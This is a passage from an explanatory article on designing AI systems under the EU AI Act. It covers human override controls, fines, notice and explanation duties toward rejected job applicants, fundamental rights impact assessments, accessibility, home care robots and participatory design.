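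- **The supply chain and modifications.** *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. They should help to answer the questions in the table of employers' changes.
- **Regulated products.** Guidance on combining the Act with product laws, such as the one on medical devices, is due by 1 August 2027.
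- **Monitoring after sale.** Guidance with a voluntary template is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for listed uses apply.

A team that waits for all of these before it designs anything will probably have too little time left to test.

### How practitioners read the Act

Most organisations in the *From Obligation to Specification* survey relied on manual checklists. If whoever writes the checklist misreads the Act, the mistake goes straight into the product.

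Even specialists make such mistakes. Langer and colleagues write that the Act prohibits AI systems that infer emotions "in high-risk contexts". The ban covers only workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Emotion recognition elsewhere is generally lawful but high-risk. A designer who relied on their sentence might abandon a companion robot's mood detection when the law instead requires her to build in oversight. *Engaged AI Governance* contains the opposite error, treating the absence of individual users' identities from logs as a legal gap. A team that followed this reading would unnecessarily collect personal data about its customers' staff.

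The same paper by Langer and colleagues cites a 2024 study by Teresa Scantamburlo and others, based on an international challenge on assessing whether software complies with the Act. Requirements on fairness, transparency and explainability were difficult to test. These requirements also have the vaguest wording, so a team can read the Act correctly and still misjudge whether its product complies.

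### Bringing the law into design work

Card decks put one legal question on each card, in plain language, for a team to discuss while it sketches. Ewa Luger, Lachlan Urquhart and colleagues tried this with data protection law in *Playing the Legal Card* (2015). They tested the cards with teams of designers and found that the designers wanted to protect users, but that legal requirements could fall outside their existing practice. This is evidence that cards can start a conversation and reveal what designers don't know, but not that the resulting products comply with the law.

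A card for the AI Act could include the question "Who can undo this decision, and how long do they have?" A lawyer should check the cards against the amended text, because a wrong card would mislead every team that uses it.

Workshops can bring together people in the supply chain who don't normally work together. The CV-ranking firm could invite the agency, a lawyer, an HR manager and two recruiters, and go through an ordinary working day one decision at a time. The lawyer may know that Article 14 requires an override, but only the recruiters know that they export the list to a spreadsheet, where they can't use it. The firm should hold at least one session with recruiters but without their manager, since they may not admit in front of the manager that they leave CVs unread.

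A design pattern records a solution to a recurring problem so that other teams can reuse it. One for the CV-ranking tool could look like this:

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Problem | The tool has wrongly rejected an applicant, and the recruiter notices |
| Duty | Article 14(4)(d): the overseer can override or reverse the output |
| Solution | A "Restore" control beside each rejected applicant, which still holds after the tool recalculates the ranking |
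| Known failure | The employer hides rejected applicants, and the control disappears with them |
| Test | The share of wrongly rejected applicants whom recruiters restore during a realistic shift |
| Responsible | The provider builds and locks the control; the employer gives recruiters the time and authority to use it |

The entries on failure and responsibility are the most useful for the Act because they show what each company can break. A pattern is only a recommendation until it is tested, and it needs retesting in a new setting because a control that works for 200 applications may be useless for 20,000.

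### Fines and enforcement

The consolidated Act, as Eduverse summarises it, sets three main ceilings for fines on companies that provide or use AI systems:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- |
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Most duties of providers and deployers, including those on oversight and AI notices | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

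The limit for large companies is the higher of the two figures. A provider with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million for an interface that makes effective oversight impossible. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower figure. Since July 2026, this has also applied to small mid-caps for the second and third kinds of breach. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would pay at most €3 million for the same interface. Member States can also provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures.

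National authorities will supervise the CV-ranking firm. If the model maker sold its own hiring tool, the Commission's AI Office would supervise it instead, as it does most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. During an inspection, its officials can ask staff for explanations, so a designer may have to tell them why users must go through two menus to reach the override. The company can offer to redesign the screen, and the AI Office can make that offer binding. If the company then breaks its promise, it risks a fine and periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

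One of the Act's bans now explicitly refers to the interface. Since 2 December 2026, a provider may not sell an AI system without reasonable safeguards if the system's features, including its "user-facing functionalities", make non-consensual intimate images a foreseeable and reproducible result. An image editor with a preset for undressing people in photographs would be an obvious case. Violations carry the Act's highest fines.

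*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November about safety incidents. Such questions do not establish a breach. No authority can fine a company for a poor oversight screen under Article 14 before December 2027. Until then, an AI Act case about an interface has to rest on Article 50 or one of the bans. A chatbot provider that hides its AI notice in the terms and conditions is therefore at risk sooner than a firm whose recruiters cannot find the override button.

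## What does the design owe to people who are subject to the system?

Most of the Act's interface duties serve people who work with a system. A recruiter, for example, gets scores she can interpret and a way to override them, but the applicant never sees that interface. The Act mainly gives applicants, patients and passers-by a right to information. The deployer is usually responsible for informing them, even though only the provider can build a system that produces the information.

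### Who must be told

Article 26 requires two notices. Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be subject to it (paragraph 7). The deployer of a system listed in Annex III that makes decisions about people, or helps to make them, must tell those people that they are subject to it (paragraph 11). An employer that uses such a system in hiring must therefore notify applicants even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

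What people receive beyond a notice depends on the kind of system and on who uses it:

| Person | Notice under Article 26? | Explanation under Article 86? | Rights assessment under Article 27? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant to a private firm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Applicant to a city council | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bank customer whose credit an AI system scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patient whom a public hospital's AI system ranks by urgency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
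| Patient whose scan an AI medical device analyses | No | No | No |
| Stadium visitor whose face a private operator matches to a list | Yes, if the match helps decide what happens to her | Only if the decision affects her significantly | No |
| Household on the AI-controlled water network | No | No | No |
| Pedestrian near a driverless car | No | No | No |

The patient with the scan does not get these rights, even though a missed tumour could harm her far more than a lost job harms an applicant. The rights cover only the uses listed in Annex III, and her device is high-risk because it is a regulated product. Medical law and the GDPR may still entitle her to information, but the AI Act does not add to it.

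Article 26(11) does not specify when, where or in what words the deployer must inform people. The requirement that information be "clear and distinguishable" covers only notices under Article 50, as the European Commission confirms in its guidelines. An employer could therefore argue that a sentence in its privacy policy is enough. A notice above the upload button on the application form would be better, because applicants could still replace a two-column CV that the software may misread.

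### The right to an explanation

The explanation that Article 86 requires from the deployer, of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements, must be "clear and meaningful". An affected person has a right to it if:

- the system has a use listed in Annex III, other than critical infrastructure;
- the deployer took the decision on the basis of the system's output;
- the decision has legal effects or affects the person similarly significantly; and
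- she considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The last condition depends on her own view, so she presumably does not have to prove harm to get an answer. But Article 86 sets no deadline for the answer and gives her no right to have the decision changed. EU or national law can restrict the right to an answer, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide that right.

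The design duties also may not cover what a deployer needs to comply with Article 86. Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to comply with their obligations in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. A provider could arguably satisfy Article 13 with a tool that doesn't let the employer explain why an applicant ranked 34th. An employer should therefore ask for this explanation function in the purchase contract.

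It is not clear when applicants become entitled to an explanation under Article 86. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, Article 113 postpones the main sections of the high-risk chapter but not Articles 85 and 86, which have formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the classification rules for listed uses apply only from 2 December 2027. The exemption for older systems in Article 111 also covers "operators", which literally includes the employer as well as the provider. An applicant could therefore go without an explanation for as long as a private employer keeps an old version of the tool.

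### What an explanation must contain after *Dun & Bradstreet*

The GDPR already gives people a similar right. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Urquhart and colleagues had described a dispute over whether this is a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice settled it in February 2025, when it recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

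A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. The assessment company, Dun & Bradstreet, later sent her a score that suggested very good credit. It told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". She could not tell from this why the operator had turned her down.

According to the CJEU, the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach the result. After the ruling, an explanation must meet these requirements:

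- **It identifies the data.** The person must be able to understand which of her personal data the system used.
- **It describes what really happened.** Plausible reasons that played no part in the result are not enough.
- **It is short and intelligible.** Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The complexity of the system is no excuse for giving no explanation.
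- **It helps her respond.** Its main purpose is to let her express her view and contest the decision.

The Court also suggested that, for profiling of this kind, a national court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, meaning one that tells the person how far different data would have changed the result.

A company cannot withhold everything by claiming trade secrets. It must give the information it considers protected to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The EU Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a business secret.

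The ruling interprets the GDPR and does not govern Article 86 directly. Courts will probably borrow from it, since "meaningful" appears in both provisions, but the two rights cover different situations:

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions covered | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Significant decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk systems, even if a person decides |
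| What it explains | How the system used her data to reach the result | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Deadline | Normally one month | None stated |
| Right to contest | Usually, under Article 22(3) | None |

A decision can count as "solely" automated even if a person takes the final step. According to Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court in *SCHUFA* (2023) treated a credit score as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. If a recruiter invites the first 30 applicants and reads nothing else, the ranking plausibly counts as the decision, and the GDPR right applies. If she reads all the CVs but the ranking influences her, the applicant may have to rely on Article 86. The log of which CVs the recruiter opened could therefore determine which right the applicant has.

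### A letter to a rejected applicant

Suppose the tool gave an applicant a score of 71 and ranked her 34th out of 200. The recruiter invited the top 30, the last of whom scored 74, and did not open the other CVs. The applicant has a degree, but the tool missed it because her CV has two columns. She asks the employer for an explanation after the high-risk rules have taken effect, and the tool does not qualify for the exemption for older systems.

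| Draft wording | Status |
| --- | --- |
| "We used an AI system to rank applications." | Required by Article 26(11), and best given before she applies |
| "It compared your CV with the job description. We invited the first 30 applicants. Nobody read your CV." | Required on request by Article 86, as the AI system's role and a main element of the decision |
| "It used your work history, dates of employment and qualifications." | Required on request by the GDPR if the ranking in effect decided |
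| "Your payroll experience raised your score. A 14-month career gap and the lack of a recognised degree lowered it." | Required by the GDPR in the same case, at least in substance; arguable under Article 86 alone |
| "Your score was 71 and your rank was 34." | The score is probably personal data she can request; the rank is arguable |
| "With a recognised degree, you would have scored 78 and ranked 24th." | Arguable: the Court accepts this method but does not prescribe it |
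| "If your CV lists a degree, the system misread it. Reply by 14 May and a recruiter will read your application." | Human review is usually required by the GDPR if the ranking in effect decided; the prompt about the degree and the easy reply are good practice |
| "You can complain to the data protection authority." | Required in the answer to a GDPR access request |
| "You can also complain to the market surveillance authority. The tool is RankRight 4.2." | Good practice |

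The counterfactual is the most useful line for her because she learns from it that one mistake changed the result. A list of factors would not be enough to show this, because she might have scored 73 without the career gap and still missed the interview. The software has to recalculate her score and compare it with the other applicants' scores. It should store what it needs for this when the employer makes the decision, because a later version of the model could give a different answer.

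A designer should also avoid choosing only flattering or convenient counterfactuals. If removing the gap would have changed the result, a letter that mentions only the degree would hide a possible case of discrimination.

An employer may not want to write "Nobody read your CV", because the sentence is evidence against any claim that a recruiter reviewed the case. If the ranking decided the outcome, the employer needs one of the GDPR's exceptions for automated decisions. The employer therefore has a reason to have somebody click through the CVs. Doing so without real review would make the letter misleading and would not necessarily take the decision outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

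### Complaints and impact assessments

People do not have to be affected by a system to complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, so a charity or a worried recruiter can also complain. The authority must take complaints into account, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a decision or compensation. The GDPR or equality law is a better route for an applicant who wants her own case reopened. A complaint under the AI Act is more useful for revealing a problem that affects many people, and it is easier for her to make one when the letter names the product.

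Consumer organisations can also bring collective actions over breaches of the Act, because Article 110 adds the Act to the laws covered by the EU directive on representative actions. This could help people who borrow money or buy home robots, but probably not job applicants, who are not normally consumers.

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a listed system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance. The assessment must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them. It must also describe how the deployer will carry out human oversight and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance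 authority.

A city council would have to complete this assessment before using an AI system to rank job applicants, but a supermarket chain would not, even if it had many more applicants. A designer working for the council could use the assessment to ask where the complaint link will appear and who will answer complaints.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended the Act to let deployers refer to relevant parts of their data protection impact assessment in their fundamental rights impact assessment, or copy them in. The template questionnaire that the AI Office must develop has to allow for this where relevant. This saves duplicate work, but a data protection assessment written only about the security of CVs would contain little about who loses interviews.

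### Accessibility

Article 16 requires providers to ensure that high-risk systems meet accessibility requirements in accordance with two directives, one on public-sector websites and apps and the other on certain products and services. This requirement benefits both operators and affected people. For example, a blind recruiter needs a ranking that her screen reader can read, and a deaf applicant needs captions in an automated video interview.

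The scope of this duty is uncertain because neither directive covers recruitment software as such when it is sold to private employers. Article 16 can be read narrowly, as repeating duties that already exist, or broadly, as extending the directives' requirements to every high-risk system. The broad reading seems better, since lawmakers would probably not have listed a separate duty that adds nothing, and Recital 80 refers to full and equal access for everyone potentially affected by AI or using it.

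The accessibility duty is easy to miss because it is not among the requirements that the conformity assessment checks. It binds only the provider, so it does not cover the employer's rejection letter, although the GDPR requires explanations under its Article 15 to be easily accessible. Accessibility can also affect the score. If an applicant needs twice as long to answer because she uses a switch instead of a keyboard, captions and large type will not help her if the system marks slow answers down.

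### Nobody oversees the robot at home

Someone who uses an AI system for purely personal purposes is not a deployer, so she does not have to assign an overseer, keep logs, notify visitors or give anyone an Article 86 explanation. If her companion robot infers a guest's mood, the GDPR will not normally apply to her, though it can apply to the maker if the maker processes the data.

The provider's duties still apply. For example, a home robot must tell a visiting nurse that it is an AI, because the European Commission applies that duty whoever owns or uses the system.

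Oversight is harder at home because there is no deployer to carry out the measures that providers may otherwise leave to deployers. The sensible conclusion is that the provider has to build in everything effective oversight needs, or supply it as a service.

If a robot that is high-risk as a medical device lifts a frail man out of bed, he cannot reach a stop button on its back. He needs a control within reach and a spoken command. When he stops the robot, it should lower him gently onto the bed rather than freeze and leave him hanging. The provider cannot assume that he has read the manual or that a relative is at home. The provider could restrict lifting to positions it has tested, and offer a call to a trained person if the robot stops twice.

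If the man has dementia and keeps ordering the robot to stop, while his daughter wants it to get him up for breakfast, the Act does not specify whose command counts, so the designer has to decide. A professional carer would have an employer, training and rules for such a conflict. The safest default is probably to obey the man when he says stop, since a late breakfast would harm him less than being moved by a machine against his will.

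### Can a system meet every duty and still violate rights?

The 2022 paper doubts that compliance would protect fundamental rights. For example, the CV-ranking tool could meet every design duty but lower scores for career gaps, which more women than men have because of parental leave. If recruiters notice this factor and consider it reasonable, the tool could indirectly discriminate against women even though every control works as designed.

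The usual reply is that the AI Act was meant to work alongside other laws. Equality law prohibits unjustified indirect discrimination, regardless of what the technical file contains. The GDPR restricts automated decisions, and national labour law protects employees. The AI Act itself also requires action under Article 82. If an authority finds that a compliant high-risk system still presents a risk to fundamental rights, it must require the company to remove that risk.

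This reply is legally sound, but it depends on somebody discovering the discrimination, which is visible only across hundreds of rejections when each applicant sees just one. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant who suspected discrimination had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although the employer's refusal to disclose anything could count towards a presumption of discrimination. A good explanation that names "career gap" as a factor helps an applicant by giving her a reason to ask for legal advice. Someone with access to the selection rates, such as the employer's equality officer, still has to compare them to show that the factor hurts women as a group.

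Other laws also treat physical and non-physical harms differently. The EU's new product liability directive covers products, including software, sold after 9 December 2026. It could help the man dropped by a defective robot, but it does not compensate an applicant merely because a tool treated her unfairly.

### Would it help to involve affected people?

The AI Act does not require participatory design, which brings the people a system will affect into decisions about it. Article 9 requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, but not to consult them. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct that promote stakeholders' participation, and Recital 96 says deployers could involve representatives of affected groups in the rights assessment.

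In *WeBuildAI* (2019), a study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, participation changed the system itself. The researchers worked with a non-profit service that transports donated food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and employees each helped to build a model of how they thought the service should choose recipients. For each donation, the system counted each model's choice as a vote, so the participants' views became the allocation rule. Lee and colleagues report that this made the procedure fairer, improved the distribution of food, and exposed inconsistencies in how employees had been deciding.

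Other projects report people's concerns but not a changed algorithm. One example is *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), for which Anna Brown and colleagues held workshops on child welfare algorithms with 83 people, including families, agency staff and service providers. Distrust of the existing child welfare system was a major reason participants felt uncomfortable with algorithmic decisions. The paper makes useful proposals for better transparency and communication.

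Hiring is a harder case than food donation because the people in the food service broadly wanted the same thing and dealt with each other repeatedly, whereas applicants compete for one job and then have no further contact. Applicants cannot vote on whom the employer hires, but they could influence whether career gaps count, whether the form lets people explain them, and how someone can correct a misread CV. People recently rejected by other employers would be good participants, since they have nothing to lose with this one.

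The provider should record what participants asked for, what it changed and why it refused the rest. It can also test the result, for example by giving 20 people the rejection letter with the missing degree and counting how many notice the error and know how to get a recruiter to read the CV. If only eight do, most applicants cannot use the explanation, even if a lawyer has approved it.
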